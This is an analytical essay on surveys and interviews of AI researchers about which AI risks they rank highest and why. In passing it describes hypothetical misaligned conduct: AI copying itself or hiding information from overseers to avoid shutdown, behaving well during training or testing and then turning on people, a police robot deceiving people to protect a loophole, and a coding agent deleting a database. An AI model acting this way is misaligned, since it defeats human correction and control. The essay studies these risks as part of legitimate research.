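Some researchers object that the survey asked for opinions about events too vague to judge. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in 2023 and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that the survey emphasizes human extinction without specifying how AI would cause it, what the hypothetical AI could do, or when it could do it. He thinks such notions are dangerous because they distract from more urgent problems that exist today.

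Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. She didn't think this had to take attention away from other problems, since different concerns "all add together as an emphasis to be careful".

Grace's reply is a good defence of asking the question, but it doesn't explain how to interpret the answers. If respondents each imagine a different disaster, a median of 5% combines estimates of different things. AI Impacts concedes part of this in its FAQ, acknowledging that it isn't clear which extremely bad outcomes researchers have in mind and that some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments.

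Vague wording may have reduced concern about wrong goals, although Van Erven and other critics fear that it exaggerates the danger of extinction. The scenario about false information mentions deepfakes, which most people have seen, and the one about dangerous groups mentions engineered viruses. The scenario in which badly set goals cause a catastrophe doesn't describe what the AI does or how anybody gets hurt. If support theory is right, concrete examples make a scenario seem more likely, so this difference in wording should push misuse up the ranking. A fair test would give half of the respondents a version of the wrong-goals scenario with an equally concrete example, such as an AI that copies itself to other computers to avoid being shut down.

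Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. He objected especially to questions that required respondents to assume HLMI would exist, which not every researcher accepts. The question about long-run outcomes makes that assumption, but respondents who didn't expect HLMI could ignore it when they rated the scenarios. Dietterich's other criticism is harder to answer. He doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and notes that nobody asked them to back up their predictions.

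### Who answered and who did not

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. If researchers who feared AI were more likely to answer than their colleagues, the results would exaggerate the field's fears. A reader called lilly made this argument in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the results. The commenter suspected that many researchers unconcerned about AI had never opened the survey, and noted that some leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60%.

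Selection can make a big difference to a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put a slightly altered version of the ESPAI's general question about extinction to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the ESPAI. The altered wording, the answer format and two years of progress in AI may account for some of this difference, but much of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

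#### How large a bias would have to be

About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% probability to extinction or something similarly bad. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to lilly that the true share would be about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to respond. In general, *q*/(1 − *q*) = *r* × *p*/(1 − *p*), where *q* is the share in the survey, *p* is the true share, and *r* is how many times as likely worried researchers were to respond. With *q* = 40% and *r* = 3, *p* is 18%.

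Christiano thought a factor of three was far too high, because the invitation described the survey as about progress in AI. Demographic groups differed by a factor of at most about 1.5, and a factor of that size would make the true share 31%. So non-response could change the headline figures considerably, but a large minority of researchers would still be worried.

The direction of the bias matters even more for the ranking. Suppose the true share of researchers seriously concerned about wrong goals in 2024 was 69%, level with the lowest of the five leading scenarios, and the survey found 46% only because of who responded. The formula then gives *r* = 0.38. Researchers worried about wrong goals would have to be less than half as likely to respond as everyone else, while worry about the other dangers made no difference to who responded. Critics of the survey suspect that people who worry about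 existential risk are overrepresented. If they are right, concern about wrong goals should be even further behind concern about the leading scenarios.

#### The checks for bias

AI Impacts took several steps to keep opinions from affecting who answered. Its invitation didn't mention risk, and it offered $50 to people whether or not they cared about the subject. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least concerned, the median would still have been 5%. This rules out a large bias from people who left partway through, but not from people who never started.

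Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded to their survey and 589 who had not. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she had ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers, and that she suspected the survey would attract more junior people. The lower response rate among highly cited researchers supports her suspicion. However, researchers in industry and academia had the same median estimate of extinction risk, and most demographic differences had little to do with how people thought HLMI would turn out.

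Perhaps the most persuasive check is that the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Activists are unlikely to describe themselves that way, so they can't be the reason this group's median was as high as 5%. Still, among people who had thought little about AI's dangers, those with a vague unease may have been more likely to fill in the survey.

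Other kinds of selection could have made researchers look less worried. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The results may also understate concern about societal harm. Mitchell criticised AI Impacts for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors study problems such as discrimination. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including attention going to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve people are too few to generalise from, but researchers with that complaint would probably have rated inequality above wrong goals.

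Christiano considered it a bigger problem that most respondents had not thought seriously about the effects of AI. Only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about them "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median estimate of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking about the danger may have raised their estimates, or people who were already worried may have thought about it more. Many of the respondents who had thought less about these impacts were probably giving a first reaction to a one-line description when they rated their concern.

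## Do other groups of experts give the same order?

If the ESPAI's order is only a first impression, people who work on AI risk for a living might rank the risks differently, especially after reading one another's reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where they asked 272 AI experts to assess 24 risks over the next five years. The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern, and misalignment didn't make the top five.

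### How the Delphi study worked

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them in writing. In October and again in November, the team showed them how everyone had answered, along with the unsigned comments, and let them change their ratings. 214 people completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and the comments can clear up disagreements that arise only because people understood a definition differently.

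Experts qualified if they had spent at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank, or had made at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of those who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, 5% in government and 4% at companies building the most advanced AI. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists risk managers from banks, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and national policymakers among the panel. The panel also included AI researchers, so it overlaps with the population that the ESPAI surveys.

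The team recruited experts through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, professional networks and a public sign-up form. It invited 826 people by the first two routes, and 20% of them took part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a study may be more worried about AI than their peers. But the panel doesn't look tilted against misalignment in particular, since about 46% of its members claimed expertise in it, compared with 31% for weapons and cyberattacks and 29% for the centralisation of power.

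For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would take no further measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. Every expert also chose, from all 24 risks, up to three that concerned them most.

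### The panel's top concerns

Weapons and cyberattacks were a top concern for 26.8% of the experts, the centralisation of power for 23.5%, and disinformation and influence for 22.1%. Next were dangerous capabilities and the loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common set of facts, both at 21.6%. Misalignment was therefore a top concern for at most 21.6%.

These shares are low partly because the experts had so many risks to choose from. If everyone had picked three of the 24 at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, and even weapons and cyberattacks received only about twice that. The margin of error for a panel of this size is at least five percentage points, so the order within the top five is uncertain, and the gap between these risks and misalignment could be small. Still, the result rules out the possibility that most people who work on AI risk see misalignment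 as one of the three biggest concerns of the next five years. Even among the panellists who claimed expertise in misalignment, probably more than half left it out.

The Delphi study divides false information, which comes first in the ESPAI, among three categories, which may be why it seems to rank lower there. The category called "false information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently. Deliberate campaigns fall under disinformation and influence, which also includes surveillance and censorship, while personalised falsehoods that trap people in separate bubbles fall under the loss of consensus reality.

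Nobody knows how many experts would have chosen a single category, but between 22.1% and 43.7% chose disinformation, the loss of consensus reality, or both. That share would be higher than the 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks unless more than about three quarters of those who chose the loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation. So this panel may well have been as worried about falsehoods as machine learning researchers are.

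### Concern and severity

Misalignment ranks closer to the top by severity. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, and misalignment for comparison. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

| Risk | Chose it as a top concern | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no further measures | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
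|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Outside the top five | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information (inadvertent) | Outside the top five | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

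Without the eight-point reduction from pragmatic measures, the figure for misalignment would be about 17%. That is about the same as the figure for competitive dynamics, the danger that companies or states racing one another will release unsafe systems. It is higher than the 12.8% for false information, even though false information has the higher average severity.

One risk can have a lower average severity than another but a higher chance of catastrophe if opinions about it are more spread out. For example, on a scale from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophe), experts might give false information a 10% chance of minor harm, 40% of substantial harm, 37% of severe harm and 13% of catastrophe, for an average of 3.53. If they give misalignment a 20% chance each of negligible, minor and substantial harm, 23% of severe harm and 17% of catastrophe, its average is only 2.97. The real distributions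 may be different, but misalignment is one of the risks on which Saeri and colleagues report more disagreement. They think this is because there are no past cases from which to estimate a probability.

The scale also makes the worst outcomes look milder than they are. Each level adds one point to the score, but the minimum financial loss rises a hundredfold from substantial to severe harm and a thousandfold from severe to catastrophic harm. The top level has no upper limit, so a cyberattack that costs $100 billion and human extinction both score 5. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide to expected harm than the average score, though it still treats all catastrophes as equal. This matters most for misalignment, because the people most worried about it often have extinction in mind.

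The panel's estimates don't show that it thought misalignment more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes the 17% estimate for misalignment. The two estimates also come from different groups of experts, because experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, with between 34 and 163 raters per risk. Specialists may have entered a field because they already thought its danger was serious, and this effect could be stronger in some fields than in others. The list of top concerns doesn't have this problem, since every expert could choose any risk.

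Other risks also ranked differently on concern and severity. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the panel's top concerns but only 20th in severity. This could be because people worry about a familiar problem even if it is unlikely to cause enormous damage, or because the severity scale doesn't measure everything that bothers them about it.

#### What mitigation changes

If companies and governments made a reasonable effort to reduce the risks, the estimated chance of catastrophe from misalignment would fall below 10%. Three societal harms would stay above 10%, and so rank higher than misalignment: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and power centralisation (11%). Dangerous capabilities and weapons would also stay above 10%.

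Perhaps the experts thought that misalignment is easier to fix. One of them, discussing power centralisation, said that the companies developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, and technical work alone would not change that. But Saeri and colleagues offer two other explanations. Work on the most serious risks may already be under way, and risks that start with a higher probability have further to fall. Their data can't distinguish between these three explanations.

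It is also not entirely clear what the experts meant by pragmatic measures, since the team described them in a single sentence. One panellist expected methods for detecting scheming AI to help with misalignment, but attributed much of the reduction to slower AI progress and to rules that force laboratories to improve their security. If others had such substantial measures in mind, the 9% figure is weak evidence of how easy misalignment would be to fix with the policies governments are likely to adopt.

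### Misaligned systems in another category

Misalignment's rank also depends on how the study separates it from dangerous capabilities. That category covers AI systems that can deceive people, design weapons, break into computers or copy themselves, and the resulting harm can be caused by malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failures. The definition of misalignment includes systems that use dangerous capabilities to seek power, so an AI that copies itself to another computer to avoid being shut down fits both categories.

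Saeri and colleagues meant the weapons and cyberattacks category to cover harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and dangerous capabilities to cover harm that could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. They admit that the two overlap in practice, so some experts who feared loss of control may have chosen dangerous capabilities and used their other two choices on something else.

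Merging dangerous capabilities with misalignment would give a combined share of between 21.6% and 43.2%, depending on how many experts chose both. The upper figure would put misalignment first by a wide margin. But it would count everyone who chose dangerous capabilities as worried about misaligned systems, and the experts' written comments suggest otherwise. The team published five comments on this risk, selected partly because they represented common views, and most are mainly about people: criminals with AI-designed malware, drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and novices who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. If these comments are typical, the category belongs at least as much with misuse as with misalignment, and reclassifying it would not put misalignment first.

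Some experts also counted fairly minor failures as misalignment. One gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a task. The expert argued that the agent was pursuing a step in its own plan that conflicted with what people wanted. This probably costs a small company a few thousand dollars. The same expert also imagined a similar failure in a national database of air passengers, and an AI in a biology laboratory that creates a deadly virus while trying to solve a human problem. Someone thinking of the company database will rate misalignment as much less severe than someone thinking of the virus.

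### The LEAP forecasts

Researchers can also compare the dangers by asking people for the probabilities of particular events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The forecasters were AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

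All three groups estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters gave a higher figure than experts even though they are often more sceptical about extreme risks. However, the threshold of 50 deaths is low enough that a single plane crash could meet it.

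The forecasters' reasons come closest to ranking the causes. They most commonly expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Misuse isn't clearly first in this order. Cyberattacks are usually misuse, but an AI that brings down a power grid by error is making a mistake in the DeepMind paper's sense, or is misaligned if it knows what it is doing. The order is also consistent with the Delphi study's result for weapons, because weapons can be an unlikely cause of 50 deaths but a likely cause of a million.

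Experts also answered several other questions under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. The table gives their median forecasts. A global catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
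|---|---|---|
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts expected cybercrime losses to rise far above the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, whether AI progress is slow or rapid. Their forecast for 2031 is about 50% higher if progress is rapid, but their estimated chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 is five times as high. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk of global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, compared with roughly 30% if it is slow.

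The experts also considered whether powerful AI would help authoritarian governments. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected that number to stay about the same until 2040. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight would join them if AI progressed rapidly.

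That is far higher than the 5% chance of a global AI catastrophe by 2050, but such a catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people. The loss of democracy in two large countries would be terrible in a different way, and the forecasts don't provide a way to compare the two harms.

For misalignment, the main limitation is that LEAP's reported questions cover outcomes without separating their causes. The catastrophe question counts both a virus that terrorists design with AI and one that an AI releases to protect itself. LEAP therefore shows that experts think AI could become one of the largest threats to human life, but not whether they worry more about misuse or misalignment.

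The LEAP forecasts also suggest that the Delphi panel was particularly worried. If an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happens by 2050, LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying this by the 62% chance they gave to such an event by 2050 gives about 16% for all causes together. The Delphi panel gave 21% to a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone by 2030, although its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because LEAP reports medians, which extreme answers hardly affect, whereas the Delphi study reports averages and also counts damage to democracy or privacy as catastrophic. Neither set of numbers measures the real danger, and Saeri and colleagues describe theirs as summaries of what experts believe.

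### People who study existential risk

The clearest exception to the usual order comes from a 2021 survey in which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked people working in AI safety and governance how AI might lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, describes five scenarios and a category for anything else.

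Three of the scenarios involve AI systems with wrong goals. In the first, AI quickly becomes far more intelligent than people and acts on goals that nobody has tested. In the second, power-seeking systems behave well during training because this is the best way to gain influence, then turn on people when something weakens human control. In the third, which is less dramatic, AI systems learn to improve what is easy to measure, such as the number of reported crimes, and neglect what people want, such as safety. A police robot with the goal of reducing reported crimes might make crimes harder to report, then deceive anyone who tried to close the loophole.

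In the fourth scenario, AI somehow provokes a war between countries, for example by undermining nuclear deterrence. In the fifth, terrorists, dictators or very rich people misuse AI. Respondents gave all five scenarios about the same probability, and gave "something else" a higher one.

If each scenario has the same share, misalignment has about three times as much as misuse, because three of the scenarios are about wrong goals. Some people might class the scenario about easy measurements as a societal harm, but even without it, misalignment would have twice as much. This is the reverse of the order in the ESPAI and among the Delphi panel's top concerns.

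The result depends on how the researchers divided the possibilities, as the ESPAI's does. If they had split misuse into terrorism, dictatorship and oligarchy, respondents might have given misuse a larger total. The large share for "something else" also means that many respondents weren't convinced by any of the five scenarios. The blogger was surprised that war and misuse did no better, because people could destroy the world with AI before it became advanced enough for the more speculative scenarios. That argument is reasonable, and these respondents presumably knew it.

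Respondents in government and policy were more concerned about war and misuse, while those in technical work were more concerned about AI that optimises for the wrong thing. The difference was roughly between 10% and 15% for a scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten. Since the technical respondents in this survey were more concerned about misalignment, technical training doesn't seem to be why machine learning researchers rank it lower.

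The reversed order is more likely due to selection, because people rarely spend their careers on AI safety unless they already take the danger of wrong goals seriously. The safety researchers' median estimate of the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe was still only about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

### Is the order peculiar to machine learning researchers?

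Concern about false information extends well beyond people who build AI. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 comparison of AI experts in the United States with the American public, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. The two groups differed much more over jobs, where 56% of the public but 25% of experts were highly concerned about losses. These figures don't measure concern about misalignment, but they make it hard to attribute the fear of false information to something special to machine learning.

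The Delphi panel is the best comparison for misuse and misalignment. Its members come from law, policy and business as well as technical research, and they had three rounds to change their minds. They still chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, and put the centralisation of power and two forms of misinformation above misalignment. Nearly half of the panel claimed to be experts on misalignment, so it should have ranked higher with them if ignorance of the arguments about it were the main reason for the ESPAI's order.

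People who study existential risk gave a different order, but they were also asked a different question. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked only about existential catastrophes, which leaves out most of the harm that deepfakes, fraud or unemployment could do. The Delphi panel considered harms of every size over just five years. Nobody has put both questions to both groups, so it isn't possible to say exactly how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the question.

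In the ESPAI, machine learning researchers put false information first when they rated their concerns. But in 2023 their median estimate of the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%. Specialists in AI safety and governance also gave a 10% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind. The questions were worded differently and asked in different years, and the researchers' estimates varied widely. Still, the typical machine learning researcher seems to be much closer to the specialists on the worst outcomes than the ranking of concerns would suggest.

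## What reasons do researchers give for putting other risks first?

If typical machine learning researchers give roughly the same odds of disaster as the specialists, something else must explain why other risks concern them more. Ratings don't include reasons, so the best evidence comes from interviews and written answers. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, presented the case for worrying about misalignment to 97 AI researchers and asked what they thought of it. More than half accepted each of its two main arguments at some point in the conversation, and seventeen brought up misuse as the bigger worry.

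### How Gates's interviews worked

Gates chose 92 of the interviewees at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations, according to *Interviews*, the project's web page. Most were young academics. Their average age was about 31, estimated from when they finished their first degrees, and 38 were doctoral students.

Gates later explained that the invitation looked like an ordinary request to take part in academic research and didn't mention AI safety, so it shouldn't have attracted people with strong views on the subject. But few people replied, and Gates acknowledges that this biased the sample. The first eleven transcripts Gates released are even less representative. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates says that five of these interviewees seemed particularly useful to talk to about safety.

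The interviews started with broad questions. In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, for example, Gates asked a computational neuroscientist about their work and then about the biggest benefits and risks of AI. Later in the interviews, Gates described AI systems with the mental abilities to replace people in every current job, asked whether and when they would exist, and presented two arguments about an AI chief executive.

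In the first argument, the owners tell the AI to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. As in Russell's argument, this objective may leave out something they want, so a highly intelligent system will not do exactly what its designers intended, which is dangerous.

In the second argument, the AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs their approval and they want a one-page memo, it can leave out anything that might make them refuse. This is instrumental convergence, so together the two arguments cover the premises about agentic AI having the wrong goals and resisting correction.

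To count the answers, an assistant read the transcripts and tagged common responses, with occasional corrections from Gates. Nobody checked all the tags, and one person could receive contradictory ones.

| Argument | People who responded | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will fail to do exactly what its designers intended | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| AI will have an incentive to avoid being switched off or limited | 91 | 55 | 51 |

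The acceptances and rejections add up to more than the number of interviewees, so at least 18 people both accepted and rejected the first argument, and at least 15 did the same with the second. The analysis counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, which gives 58% for the first and 60% for the second. If we don't count people who also called it invalid, at most 39% accepted the first and 44% the second. At least a large minority accepted each argument, but whether a majority did depends on the counting rule.

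Interviewees who rejected the first argument often expected normal AI development to solve the problem, though the tag for this answer covered many different remarks. Other common objections were that humans have alignment problems too, that tests would catch the failures, that nobody would design such an objective, and that alignment doesn't need to be perfect. The most common objections to the second argument were that designers would avoid creating the incentive or that people and other AI systems would monitor the AI.

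Besides the 17 people who thought misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, 11 said that advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks, and seven said they would need to know the type of AI before they could discuss its safety. Gates didn't ask everyone to compare misalignment with other dangers, so the 17 are a minimum, and many of the other 80 might also have said misuse was the bigger problem if asked.

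### Researchers who fear automated AI research

Researchers raised quite different worries in more recent interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that help develop better AI. If each generation speeds up work on the next, progress could become extremely fast and eventually continue without human help. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

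Field and colleagues selected 182 people to invite. They found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. They deliberately included contrarians, but nearly all the participants had a reason to have already thought about automated research. The whole interview was about this one risk, so the answers don't show how many people would have mentioned it unprompted.

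Researchers can fear automated AI research without fearing misalignment. In 18 of the transcripts, Field and colleagues found the idea that automation would amplify every other AI risk, including misuse. In 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six raised the concentration of power, six the loss of jobs or human relevance, and three the commercial pressure to use such systems quickly. The paper's abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, which is hard to reconcile with a count of six.

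Seven participants worked at companies building the most advanced AI, and four more had done so in the past. Those currently at these companies mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, whereas academics more often expected major obstacles. Most participants who had little concern about the risks were academics. But 20 participants considered the risk severe, so they must have included at least nine of the 14 who had never worked at a leading company.

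The two groups also described very different workplaces. Every participant at a leading company reported regular discussions about AI that improves itself, and one was impressed that the leaders brought up the dangers unprompted. An academic said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Participant 10, a former company researcher, thought people inside the companies had seen arguments against rapid progress fail repeatedly.

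Factors other than experience could also explain this. Participants pointed out that people who already believe in transformative AI tend to leave universities for these companies. More sceptical participants added that the companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do to please investors. Still, the ESPAI probably underrepresents researchers at leading companies, who seem less likely than conference authors to consider dangerous AI a remote possibility.

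### People are the danger, not machines

Many researchers who worry more about misuse accept that AI will be powerful, but expect the harm to come from whoever controls it. One respondent to the UCL survey wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", and blamed criminals, armed forces and greedy corporations for how they use much less capable systems. A participant in an AIhub discussion about AI and extinction said that how humans use the technology was "the ultimate question". The participant thought there would be no problem if people acted responsibly, but admitted that this was perhaps too naïve.

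Nearly a quarter of the answers about researchers' greatest worry mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. The team sees some evidence that researchers divide moral responsibility, accepting it for the research but leaving society responsible for how people use it. A wish to avoid blame can't fully explain the focus on misuse, because two thirds of the same respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects.

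The existence of bad people is a strong reason to worry about AI that does only what people tell it to. A dictator's surveillance system can do terrible harm without having goals of its own, and dictators exist. But the existence of bad people is a weaker reason to dismiss misalignment, because it isn't evidence about whether a system might act against the wishes of good people. A researcher who dismisses misalignment for this reason also has to believe that AI will remain under somebody's control.

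Some of Gates's interviewees said that humans have alignment problems too. Companies already employ people whose goals differ from their own, and the companies usually survive. If an AI chief executive were no more capable than a human one, a badly aligned AI might be no worse than a dishonest human. However, an AI might be able to run thousands of copies of itself or work a hundred times faster than the auditors, which a human can't do. Whether the comparison is reassuring depends on how far AI systems will exceed human abilities and whether people will give them the authority to use those abilities.

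### The problem is far off

In early 2022, many researchers thought advanced AI was far off. Of Gates's 97 interviewees, 73 said at some point in the interview that it would eventually exist. Among those 73, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later still, while 28% were very uncertain. Some gave more than one answer. A researcher who thinks the danger is a century away can accept the arguments about misalignment and still worry more about current harms such as deepfakes.

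A smaller group thought that advanced AI would never exist, usually because they couldn't see current methods leading to it. This is a much stronger objection, because if they are right, the problem never needs to be solved, even later. But the opinion was not always firm. Of the thirty people who said at some point that advanced AI wouldn't happen, nine also estimated when it might.

These interviews took place months before the release of ChatGPT, but some researchers still doubted in 2025 that AI could do original research. One doctoral student told Field and colleagues that current language models couldn't produce ideas that change a whole field, partly because even experts struggle to recognise such ideas in advance. A professor from China said that people there don't believe in an intelligence explosion and "think it's years ahead".

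The UCL survey suggests that researchers' expectations about AI make a limited difference to which risks worry them most. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental tasks, but didn't define the term. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

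Researchers who expect AGI are about five times as likely to put these dangers first, but about 95% of them still name something else. Some may think AGI is inevitable but distant, and O'Donovan and colleagues didn't ask when they expected it. Still, the result shows that believing AGI is coming is not enough to make most researchers put misalignment first.

### Engineers will fix it as they go

Researchers who expect advanced AI may also expect their colleagues to make it safe. Several common objections in Gates's interviews were that engineers would test systems before releasing them and notice anything wrong, that they would choose a better objective, and that a person or another AI would catch a system that started to hide information. Some interviewees also assumed that companies, governments or society in general already had the problem under control.

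There is a good case for this optimism. Engineers rarely solve a problem completely before they build anything, and they learn most from versions that fail in minor ways. A company that sells an AI assistant has a strong incentive to fix it if it ignores customers' instructions. And if alignment only has to be good enough, as some of Gates's interviewees argued, then small differences between a system's goals and people's goals may do little damage.

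Tests provide less reassurance if a system behaves differently when it is being tested. The AI chief executive in Gates's second argument passes its review because it leaves something out of the memo. Its owners might approve hundreds of such memos and take them as evidence that everything was fine. An interviewee who relies on tests therefore needs a reason to think the tests would expose this behaviour, such as a way to examine the system's reasoning directly. The answer that nobody would design a bad objective is also weak, because the argument it responds to assumes that the designers meant well and failed.

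Fixing problems along the way also takes time, and the people Field and colleagues interviewed were most pessimistic about having enough of it. The 17 who feared that AI would outpace human understanding and control in effect doubted that engineers would keep up. Participant 12, a professor, predicted that once AI could carry out the whole research process, humans would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them "by all means". An engineer who has a year between generations of AI can study one before building the next. If the gap shrinks to a month and AI systems do most of the building, that engineer may never catch up.

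Automation could also speed up safety work. If AI systems can do the research that makes AI more capable, they can presumably do some of the research that makes it safer. The disagreement is then about whether people could trust safety research done by systems whose own safety is in question, and whether companies would devote enough computing power to it. Participant 6, who worked at a leading company, expected the change to be gradual and visible, which would leave more time to react than in the most dramatic scenarios.

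### The distraction argument

These three reasons are about where the danger lies. Critics who make the distraction argument object instead to talk of misaligned or superhuman AI, which they think does harm now by drawing attention away from people whom AI is already hurting.

The best-known version is a reply to an open letter. On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Three days later the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, published a response through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023).

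They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media. But they argued that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. They listed worker exploitation, mass data theft, the rapid growth of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

Besides the lost attention, they argue that describing AI systems as powerful minds makes people trust the output of programs like ChatGPT too much. They also argue that it misplaces blame, since "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". If the public thinks of AI as an independent force, a company can present the damage done by its product as something that simply happened.

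They also ask who gets to choose the priorities. The letter said that unelected technology leaders should not decide the future of AI. In their response, Margaret Mitchell and her three co-authors agreed, and added that academics who depend on Silicon Valley money shouldn't decide it either. They wanted a say for migrants subject to automated border controls, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The letter had cited the group's own paper, "Stochastic Parrots".

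Other researchers share the concern about attention. Tim van Erven objected to the ESPAI on the grounds that vague talk of extinction hides more urgent problems. The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Scientific American that some people in the AI community were uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk for the same reason.

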